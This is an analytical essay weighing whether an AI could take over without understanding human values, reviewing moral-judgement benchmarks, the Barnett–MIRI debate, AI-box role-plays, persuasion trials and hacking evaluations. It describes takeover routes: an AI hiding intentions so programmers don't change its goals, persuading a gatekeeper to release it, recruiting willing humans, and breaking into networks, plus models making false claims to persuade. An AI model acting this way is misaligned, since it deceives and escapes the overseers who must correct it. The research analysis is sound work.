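Newer models score about as high on ETHICS-style questions as they can, given how often people disagree about the answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) picked 500 ETHICS questions that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or verbal clues, and had three people relabel each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since replaced by newer models, matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the questions. Pairs of human labelers agreed with each other 88.1% of the time.

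The comparison slightly favors the models, because matching a majority of three is easier than matching one person. Judging by the same figures, a single annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time, although that annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. By either comparison, the models are close to the level at which a "wrong" answer may just be a reasonable minority opinion.

Scores are less even outside English. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of the commonsense questions and 93% of the utilitarian ones, but only 44.5% of the virtue questions. The virtue task uses the same strict scoring that lowered the 2020 models' scores, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's difficulty came from Japanese ideas about character. The best model built for Japanese averaged just under 50% across all tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

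Models from different companies also share moral leanings. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten frontier models from nine providers make 29,134 choices between pairs of acts, and rated the acts with the Elo system used in chess. The acts were grouped by moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (roughly, purity and the sacred). Sanctity came last in every model, and authority came first in eight of the ten. The leaning was mild, with an average gap of 47 points between authority and sanctity, which by the usual Elo formula means preferring the authority act about 57% of the time. People differ a lot in how much they value sanctity, so models that all rank it last may represent some people's values better than others'.

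Irrelevant details can still change a model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe an experiment in which incidental emotional content shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how much verdicts depend on details such as which word or position stands for which answer. Claude Opus 5 showed a large bias of this kind with reasoning turned off and almost none at its highest reasoning setting, while a low level of reasoning did not reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 5. At least some of this sensitivity therefore seems to come from too little reasoning, and a model that corrects itself when it reasons more probably had the knowledge already.

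Other inconsistencies are poor evidence of ignorance for a different reason. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This makes it harder to predict what the model would do, but the model needs some knowledge of different people's values to tell a conservative and a progressive what each would like to hear.

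### Knowing what and knowing why

A schoolchild can learn that stealing is wrong without being able to explain why, and may then misjudge an unusual case. A 2023 paper on the ValueDCG benchmark proposed testing separately whether a model knows what people value and whether it knows why. Machidon and colleagues made a similar distinction by asking both people and models to choose the principles behind each verdict from a list that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping, justice and gratitude.

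Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of reasons as the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in either. For acts judged wrong in the commonsense task, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two frontier models. They concluded that models can reach the same verdicts as people on different moral grounds, so agreement can be misleadingly reassuring.

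People also reached the same verdicts for different reasons, and their reasons overlapped with each other's only a little more than with the models'. The high overlap between models is more striking. If several companies' models give much the same reasons, a second model is a weaker check on the first than a second person would be. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reason a model gives may not be what caused its answer.

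*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, tests moral reasoning by having models write essays about dilemmas. Philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include, and the researchers scored the essays against these lists. The best models included about 60–75% of the points.

Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. They asked models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists by three frontier models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% with a checklist after scoring 70.9% with essays. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke *MoReBench*'s rule that the points should be general. When they rewrote those lists, the models' essay scores rose by 18.4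 points on average.

They also counted the points that appeared in only one side's lists, and found 2.26 times as many in the models' lists as in the philosophers'. This count is less convincing because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and the ratio was highest for GPT-5.4's own lists, at 4.44.

Small models also did surprisingly well. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, covered 85.7%. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It might also show that listing the considerations in a dilemma is the easy part, since many of them recur from one dilemma to the next. But an AI that can list them knows at least something about what people care about, and small models could already do this in 2023.

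Listing moral considerations is easier than noticing them in real life. Kilov et al. (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests give the model a neat story in which the morally relevant facts already stand out. A bank's model reading thousands of payment records, by contrast, would have to notice that one widow has suddenly sent her savings to a stranger. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could separate morally relevant facts from irrelevant ones and recognise when they needed more information. Their results suggested that ordinary tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. Lazar also co-wrote this paper, so the pessimistic and optimistic findings don't simply come from opposing groups of researchers.

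In some tests, the model has to come up with a good course of action. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared the solutions that people and models proposed to dilemmas when they were not limited to the two bad options given. People's solutions averaged 74.5 out of 100 for ethical quality, compared with 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 89.2 for GPT-5's. People and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored lowest on practical wisdom.

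### Imitation and understanding

Many philosophers would still deny that any of these models understands morality. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people usually attribute someone's good moral judgement to that person's underlying understanding, and that this inference is unsafe for language models.

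*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some evidence for the facsimile view. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, the last two of which involve reasoning from general principles. Most adults do not reason that way, but models of all sorts and sizes do, however the researchers phrased the request. Some models also gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to alignment training that teaches models to sound mature, though they acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is only correlational.

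This matters if someone wants to hold a model responsible for its actions or trust it with a difficult decision. But the ignorance version is only about knowledge of human values, and a system that perfectly imitated people's moral judgements in every possible case would have that knowledge, even if it had no commitments.

A model that has only learned phrases might give the expected answer about a broken promise but a useless one about an unfamiliar case, such as making a million digital copies of a person. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that researchers can identify which moral concern a text involves from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. This suggests that the model forms moral concepts and doesn't just choose suitable words at the end, but it doesn't show that those concepts would match people's in situations nobody has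 written about.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Barnett, whose essay had started the 2019 thread, argued in October 2023 that abilities like these should make people more optimistic. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he claimed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and could give its judgements in plain text when asked. An AI that merely understood people might lie about their values or stay silent. If developers could soon describe any outcome to a model like GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement, they would have an adequate "human value function" that they could build into a machine. This would solve much of the value identification problem, which Barnett thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had described as hard.

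In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a machine that makes whatever its user specifies come true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to increase her distance from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Soares had also written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

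Unlike the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," GPT-4 usually did what people meant, even when their instructions left out most of what they cared about. Barnett said he wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

They answered that Barnett had misread the examples. Soares recalled people at the time saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and learn what it needed to know about value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the Outcome Pump is not an AI and that the story is about how much information human values contain. He thinks this matters because developers would have to get all that information into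 what a superintelligence wants, not because a superintelligence would find human values hard to predict.

Bensinger, who wrote the 2013 essay about the indifferent genie, went through Barnett's examples one by one and argued that the broom has a wrong goal, not a wrong belief. He also pointed to a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky described an AI built to produce smiles. The AI asks its programmers in English whether it may inject people with heroin, and they add a penalty for giving people drugs. Later it thinks of altering people's brains instead, realises that the programmers would stop it, and behaves reassuringly so that they won't change its goals. This AI understands its programmers quite well, and their patches fail much as they do in the repair version.

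He also doubted that GPT-4's moral judgements were much use for alignment. A short program can query GPT-4 about which outcomes are good, but another short program could "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good", and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. People could already supply human judgements, so he asked what developers gained by getting them from an AI.

One commenter answered that a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision at hand, while a language model can be part of the AI and follow its whole train of thought. Models can also make millions of judgements at low cost, which is why Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model's own judgements in training. So Bensinger's comparison understates how much a legible source of value judgements helps. But he has a good point about a much more capable AI trying to get the best possible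 verdict from that source. The AI might find outcomes that the language model wrongly approves of, or learn to describe bad outcomes attractively, and it could do the same to a person on the phone.

Barnett restated his view a year later because he thought his careless wording had misled people. He said that alignment researchers around 2015 often imagined an AI rigidly following a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't usually treat instructions that way. This claim is about models' behavior, so how well it holds depends on what they do when they could gain by ignoring what their users meant.

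### Language ability arrived early

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general scientific ability. This matters more for the takeover question than who had said what. He called it "an update to some of our models of AI", but denied that it made alignment look easy, because his belief that alignment was hard had never depended on AI being bad at language.

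Barnett also found a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said and that he would try to remember it. People later disagreed about what this proves. The original comment compared this gap to the few decades between the first computers that could play a legal game of chess and the ones that beat grandmasters. On that reading, a few decades could still separate GPT-4 from a takeover. But Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected AIs to understand language only just before AGI, too late to use that ability for alignment.

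A reader who reviewed Barnett's post said that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence would be able to work out human values, but expected no helpful system to be able to do it first. The reviewer said language models had proved this view wrong, because they can extract approximate human values and have not killed everyone. Another possible reason for pessimism was that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that had grown from a simple seed with little exposure to people. Soares also granted that this reason does not apply to language models.

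Both sides were therefore partly right. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had long distinguished knowing what people value from caring about it, and GPT-4 did not refute that distinction. Barnett was right that AI gained useful knowledge of human values sooner than they expected, while it was still too weak to take over. Maxwell's objection depends only on Barnett's point, because it is about what an AI knows when it becomes able to take over.

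### Two meanings of "human values"

Much of the 2023 discussion made no progress because the participants used "human values" in two ways. Barnett meant roughly what people say they value, including their judgements about situations described to them. ETHICS tests knowledge of values in this sense. Yudkowsky often meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection. His proposed goal for a very powerful AI, "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for longer.

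What people value now can differ greatly from what they would value after hearing from those affected and thinking it over honestly. Suppose a language model were trained on everything written in Britain up to 1750. It would predict very well what educated people then thought about punishment, marriage and slavery, and would score highly on a version of the ETHICS benchmark written by those people. Even if they would have rejected slavery after hearing from the enslaved and thinking it over honestly, the model's high score would not show that it knew this. No current test can show whether a model today knows what people today would conclude after similar reflection, because nobody has the answers to mark it against.

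Soares suggested a partial test during the discussion. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it came up with something like coherent extrapolated volition on its own. He did not expect upcoming models to pass. He considered the test only loosely related to the ability he cared about, since a model could identify the need for reflection without being able to predict where it would lead.

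Barnett thought it unreasonable to expect an AI to say what humanity would want after ideal reflection, since ordinary people can't say that either. He did not think Yudkowsky's early essay asked for more than the judgements people would actually make. Bensinger answered that a standard well above human moral judgement was reasonable and that MIRI had always asked for one, but he said this wasn't the main disagreement. He thought it takes less information to make a superintelligence accept correction than to make it behave like a trustworthy person, and much less than to make it carry out coherent extrapolated volition. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down, without solving any moral philosophy.

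This makes the more demanding meaning of "human values" less important for the ignorance version than it first seems. An AI can know that people object to being killed or losing control of their future without knowing where centuries of reflection would lead, since anyone can learn this by asking people. If "understanding human values" requires knowing the results of ideal reflection, then an AI could easily take over without understanding them, but no human understands them in that sense either. Maxwell's opponents would be right by definition, and their claim would not describe anything special about AI.

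The demanding meaning matters more once an AI has power. An AI that took control to give people what they say they want might permanently fix the opinions of its time, as the model from 1750 would have done with slavery. Such an AI would know what people valued when it took over but still lack an important part of understanding human values.

### What an ignorant AI would look like in these tests

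Language models became good at answering moral questions while they were still unable to take over the world. GPT-3 did little better than guessing on several ETHICS tasks in 2020, and GPT-4 answered most of the questions correctly by 2023, but neither model could have taken over. A clear case of the ignorance version would be an AI that did badly on moral questions while it grew good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. In the earlier calculation, the order seen in language models is evidence that *u*₁, the chance that an AI lacks knowledge of human values when its route to power doesn't require that knowledge, is low for systems that learn from human text.

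The evidence does not extend to agents that learn by trial and error from scratch, or to those whose makers have kept them away from material about humans. Researchers would have to test these agents separately, and some of the agents could not read the questions. A language model's good score also would not show how a larger system behaves when the model is only one of its parts. For example, the system might use the model to word an email but decide whether to send it without using the model.

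A high score is also no evidence of a model's motivation, and models sometimes act against what they evidently know. It is weak evidence even of how well a model can predict people, because what people approve of often differs from what they do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports an October 2026 study in which four recent Claude models rated the motives at work in a scenario, answering each version of the survey in the roles of 200 different people. The title gives the main finding. A model with that bias may know that cruelty is wrong and still underestimate how often people are cruel. It would be a poor guide to malicious people, though perhaps not to kind ones.

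## Experiments on whether persuasion needs a deep model of people

Maxwell gave the example of an AI that must understand people deeply because it has to talk its way out of a box. The example goes back to role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. People kept telling him that a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. He answered that an AI much smarter than they were would persuade them to let it out. When they said that no words could do that, he offered to play the AI himself.

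The other player was the gatekeeper, who could release the AI or refuse. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky paid him $10, or $20 in the second game. Under the rules he later wrote down, the AI player can't offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released. The gatekeeper can resist however he likes, even by dropping out of character, but he has to keep talking. Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won the first and lost the other two.

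A single success refutes anyone who is certain that such persuasion is impossible. But the games provide little evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He picked his early opponents from people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so nobody can check whether he won by understanding his opponent or with an argument that would have worked on many people. A gatekeeper who gave in lost some money but released nothing dangerous. A human also played the AI and brought a human's understanding of people to every game, so the results can't show whether a persuader without that understanding would have failed.

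### Facts and tailoring

Researchers can now vary how much information a language model has about its listener and measure how its persuasiveness changes. If a model persuades people by understanding them individually, it should be much more persuasive when it has more information about them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

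Some of the models received information about the person. In the simplest version, this was the person's first rating and a written explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers added facts such as age, gender and party, and used all of this to train the model or to choose among its draft replies. On average, personalisation added less than half a point, and no method of doing it added more than one point. Several other changes mattered more:

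| What the researchers changed | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Gave the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Used ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Had a predictor of persuasion choose each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Replaced a fixed message with a conversation (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Used a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

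Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies that depend more on sympathy with the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. The number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

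The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy probably came from making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

These results count against Maxwell's assumption, but less than the small effect of personalisation suggests. Every model could read what the person typed during the conversation, and may have learned enough about them from that. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, as one would expect if answering a particular person's doubts helps. But the model can also make more claims in a conversation.

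The predictor in the table is a simple model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The predictor has to capture what tends to change British adults' minds, but not why it does or whether they are better off as a result.

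### Debates with GPT-4

An earlier experiment seemed to show that personal information matters a lot. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

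When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of moving towards its side than towards that of a human opponent without the information. When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human, and humans did not clearly benefit from having it.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the information raised the odds by 49%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal information can out-argue ordinary people, but weak evidence that the information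 was the reason.

If the benefit is real, the larger trial may have found so little of it because its models could write longer messages. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the debate's three stages. With room for so few points, it helps to know which one will appeal to a retired teacher and which to an unemployed 20-year-old. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4's writing style when it had personal information, and they suspect that it raised different issues instead. Hackenburg's models had no such length limit, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. At least one of those claims is likely to suit almost any listener, so making many can compensate for not knowing the individual. Researchers could test this by varying both message length and the amount of personal information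 in one experiment.

Trials also differ in the kinds of messages they tailor and the personal traits they tailor them to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects in Hackenburg's trial with a 2024 finding that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) explains that the 2024 work covered advertising and health messages as well as political appeals. Personality may be a better guide to which advertisement someone will like than age is to which tax argument they will accept.

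Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A persuader who can't read people well may therefore do better with generic appeals.

Personal details clearly help in fraud. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, AI-written scam messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. People were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a co-worker as on one from a generic organisation. But a scammer can copy a co-worker's name from a company website without learning anything about what the victim believes or wants.

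### AI against expert persuaders

If an AI's main advantage is the number of claims it can make, it should persuade better than even expert humans, and slowing it down should remove most of its lead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

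| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place at any point in their old conversations. They learned to make about 50% more checkable claims, but they still lost.

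The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

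Many of the human persuaders relied on their understanding of people. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported using stories, appeals to the listener's values or sympathetic questions more than facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

The slowed-down AI still matched some of the world's best debaters. The speed and length of its arguments explain why it normally beats them, but not how it matches them without that advantage. A persuader who makes only a dozen claims has to choose them fairly well, and a fact about hospital waiting times persuades only someone who cares about getting treated. So the AI evidently uses some knowledge of what people care about. But this knowledge is general, and a language model can learn it from the millions of human arguments in its training text without working out what a particular listener thinks.

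Some of the effect may come from the listeners. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model argued with every participant, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's opinions are fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people deferred to an AI assistant more than to an expert on everyday decisions, even when the assistant had not adapted its advice to them.

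### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper who comes to agree with a boxed AI may still not open the box. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, a conversation of about seven minutes with a model raised the share who signed a real petition with their name and email address by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

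The conditions that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures in either experiment. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model freely combine all the others raised them by 23.7 points.

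So the number of claims can't fully explain persuasion when the goal is to get people to act. Perhaps understanding the person matters more here, because the best strategy let the model adapt to them during the conversation. But the benefit was modest, since all eight strategies worked and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and a model doesn't need much insight to get a supporter of nuclear disarmament to sign a petition for it.

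In the trial with expert persuaders, the AI also competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. The listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Those ratings are poor evidence that the AI understood them better, because people who have just been persuaded tend to rate everything about the conversation more highly. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently affect how much they gave.

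### A listener who can't be charmed

Most persuasion trials record how far people's opinions moved, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they rarely measure the psychological process behind the change. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone believes and wants "theory of mind". To find out whether a persuader has used it, researchers need a listener who can't be persuaded any other way.

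In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and the listener knows only five. The listener is a simple program that always picks the proposal that best fits its fixed preferences, given the facts it has. It answers questions honestly but never volunteers information.

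Two of the missing facts would bring the program round to the persuader's proposal. The other two would ruin this by making a rival proposal look best. A persuader who tells the program everything therefore loses. One who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of mentioning neither harmful fact. The part in square brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come up, given that neither harmful one does. P peaks at 7.5% with six facts and then falls, so simply saying more does not work on this listener.

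Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, as persuaders. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener, a computer program, knew and wanted. In the other half, the persuader had to ask. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who first played a role with assigned likes and dislikes and later followed their own. The table gives the percentage of games that each persuader won.

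| Listener | Human, beliefs hidden | o3, beliefs hidden | Human, beliefs shown | o3, beliefs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Person playing a role | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Person with their own values | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

When o3 had to discover the program's beliefs, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people playing a role, it asked even fewer questions, less than one every two games, but won about half the games. Moore and colleagues found that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the program had heard the same facts in place of the people.

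People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they are cooperative. They often said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person might go along with the persuader. People almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so they weren't being foolish. In the games where people followed their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

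This is the clearest evidence against inferring deep understanding from persuasion, because the same model persuaded people well but failed when it had to find out what its listener believed. o3's main weakness was in discovering beliefs, since when it could see the program's beliefs, it used them far better than the human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues also allow that o3 may have been bad at planning several steps ahead or poorly suited to a listener that gave so little feedback. The 94% is a rough figure because it comes from a small number of games with human listeners, as few as 18 in one condition.

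The human persuaders had a similar gap. They could work out the program's beliefs when they had to, but only 2% of their conversations with people playing a role would have persuaded the program. Even people who have a deep model of others seem to make little use of it in ordinary persuasion.

### Knowing a belief without using it

A model can also infer what somebody believes and then fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested models on short stories of this kind and found that even the leading models of the time were much better at recognising a state of mind than at predicting the behaviour that follows from it.

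Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same test to three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what she would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model must have consistently made the same mistake, perhaps by treating the character as if she knew everything the reader knows.

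Help closed much of this gap. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, Llama's predictions were right 63.2% of the time, and a little extra training on an answered example raised this to 69.7%. So the model could make many of these predictions but usually didn't without help. Other gaps were harder to close. OpenAI's small open model, GPT-oss-20B, judged a character's behaviour correctly only 3.1% of the time, and only 42.2% after seeing worked examples from other kinds of story. All three models also had trouble following how beliefs change over time.

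The evidence on whether newer models have overcome these weaknesses is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) found that an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, did better than people when the program's beliefs were visible and worse when they were hidden, so the move to o3 did not close the gap. But o3 is more than a year old, and today's leading models are much better at planning and at long tasks, so they might well ask the program the right questions. The 2026 trial with expert persuaders used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it measured changes in opinion, not whether the models could work out what people believed. If a newer model passed Moore's test, that would show that persuasive AIs can also be good at reading people, but not that they have to be, since o3 persuaded people without that skill.

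### Wary people and high stakes

An AI's success at persuading people in these trials is therefore weak evidence that it has a deep model of them. It is better evidence that the AI knows, in general, which arguments people respond to. The trials are a reason to somewhat raise *r*, the chance in the earlier calculation that the first workable route to a takeover needs no deep model of people. This makes little difference for language models, which learn about people from text anyway. It matters more for an AI trained in some other way, which might need only a large stock of arguments and a rough prediction of their effects.

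None of the trials tested anything like an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out of a box. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose and no particular reason to be on guard. Across the first two experiments against experts, the AI moved opinions by an average of about 14 points out of 100. A gatekeeper whose willingness to open the box rose from 5 to 19 would still keep it shut. The effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

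Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. One likely reason is that few people outside a paid survey will spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

The trials also provide little evidence about long-term deception. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets round their judgement by deceiving them. Many of the claims in these trials were false, but the models were still mostly presenting arguments. By contrast, a con artist who spends months winning a widow's trust has to remember what he has told her, notice when she starts to doubt him and work out whom she might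 ask for advice. Those skills are close to the ones o3 lacked when the program's beliefs were hidden.

How well an AI must understand people to persuade them may depend on what happens when it fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A phone fraudster can rely on a script and many calls because a person who hangs up does him almost no harm. But a boxed AI may have only a few gatekeepers, and the first one to report it could end its chances. It would have to judge a particular person correctly without giving itself away, so Maxwell may well be right that this would take a deep model of people.

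Few of today's AIs are in that kind of box. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. An AI seeking human help could look among them for people already willing to give it, so it would not have to change a wary person's mind.

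## Measured abilities that depend little on modelling people

An AI could also gain power without much persuasion. It might break into computers, speed up the development of stronger AI, invent new technology or control machines. None of these obviously requires knowing what people want. If an AI could get very good at them while understanding little about people, that would seriously weaken Maxwell's argument. Today's systems are very good at some of these tasks and surprisingly bad at others.

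### Breaking into computers

The clearest recent gains are in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far an AI can get into them without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range, with stronger security and no entry route deliberately left open by its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

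AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

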